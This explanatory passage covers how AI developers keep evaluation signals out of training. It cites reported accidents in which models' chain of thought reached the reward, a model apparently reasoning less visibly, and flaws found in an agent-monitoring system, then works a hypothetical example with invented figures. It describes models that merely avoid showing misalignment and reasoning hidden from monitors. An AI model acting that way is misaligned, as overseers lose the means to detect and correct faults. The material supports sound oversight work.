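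Keeping a signal out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure on it, because a developer can still select with it. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI counts signs of misalignment at each stage and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. A developer who repeatedly changed a run until the signs disappeared could end up with a model that merely avoids showing them. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also gets a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also evaluates how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

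Laboratories have found it hard to follow their own rules about which signals to hold back from training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The chain of thought was also exposed in an older model, Opus 4, apparently because of confusion about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid such exposure at all.

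Redwood, a safety research organisation, estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of examples contain the error, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way, because at a rate of 0.01% it takes about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one. For such cases, Redwood suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in a stored episode and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is receiving information it shouldn't.

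It isn't clear how much harm these errors did. Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the errors are the main reason. Training on a model's output may also shape its reasoning if the model doesn't clearly separate the two. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its risk report.

OpenAI has had similar accidents, in which it graded its models' chain of thought during RL. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the models' reasoning less useful to monitors, and mostly agrees. Even if nobody trains against a monitor, it may become less useful as models change, because it needs visible reasoning to read. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that,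 according to safety researchers, OpenAI's model Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

### What embedded evaluators can check

An outside laboratory that only asks a model questions can't tell whether the developer trained it on similar questions. The laboratory would have to see the training data and the graders to find out. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

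On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide training data, versions of models from different points in training, and records of how it intervened.

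This access could let Apollo check whether a held-back signal stayed out of the reward. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of employee-level access.

An earlier pilot had tighter limits. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The findings were useful to OpenAI, but people outside the company had less information because the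 evaluators could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

### Dividing the signals for one system

The developer of the research assistant has more signals than it should train on. It can assign them to training, selection or holding back in the following order, starting with the signal it most needs to keep reliable.

First, the developer reserves a final check, which should be the signal closest to true value and preferably one too slow or scarce to train on anyway. It sets aside a batch of the two-day assessments and the follow-up with councils after a year. A few hundred assessments would make a poor training set, so the developer loses little by reserving them.

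Next, the developer looks for signals with similar errors. It takes reports with trusted outcomes, including polished but unhelpful ones like C, subtracts the trusted score from each signal and compares the errors. Suppose the expert panel, the paid raters and the users all overrate C, but the outside laboratory's private test does not. Training on the panel's scores would then make the raters and users less useful as checks, so the laboratory's test is the better signal to hold back. The developer leaves out the AI judge because its scores mostly repeated the accuracy check.

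Third, the developer tests how training affects each remaining candidate. For the panel, it trains small versions of the assistant with different weights on the modelled panel score, then has the two-day team decide which reports are useful. The developer can also use the modelled score as a filter, having the assistant write new drafts until one passes. The odds formula applies to reports as well as models. The figures are invented.

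| Panel's weight in training | Useful drafts | Likelihood ratio of approval | Useful reports after the filter | Drafts per approved report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 3 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.5 | 55% | 1.4 |

A weight of 0.25 gives the best result here, as it does in one row of the three-direction model, and full weight makes both the drafts and the filter worse. But a weight of 0.25 beats leaving the panel out of training by only two percentage points. If the trials were small, the developer could reasonably use the panel only as a filter and generate the extra drafts. A second draft takes much less compute than a second training run, so selection is much more practical for reports than for whole models.

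The developer should not put user ratings in the reward and also rely on them to approve a launch, which is what OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In this example, the developer keeps user ratings out of the reward and investigates if thumbs-down ratings rise after release. It also reserves the assistant's written reasoning for monitors and doesn't show it to any grader.

The developer also sets the rules for selection before any results arrive. It might allow four finalists, have the outside laboratory test each one once, and ask only whether each passes. The two-day team uses one set of questions to decide when to stop training and a new set to test the final version. If it reused the first set, it would be testing the model on questions that had already influenced it.

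During training, someone outside the training team should check that these divisions are still in place. They can take stored episodes, change the user ratings or the written reasoning, and recalculate the reward, which should stay the same. They should also read a sample of what each grader received, with extra examples from the end of the run.

The developer decides in advance what to do if the reserved check finds a fault. It is usually better to return to an earlier version, find out which training signal rewarded the fault, correct that signal, and test the new version on new questions. Adding the reserved check to the reward would be quicker, but the check would then no longer provide independent evidence of whether the fault was fixed. If the developer still wants to train on it, it needs to reserve another check before the next run begins.
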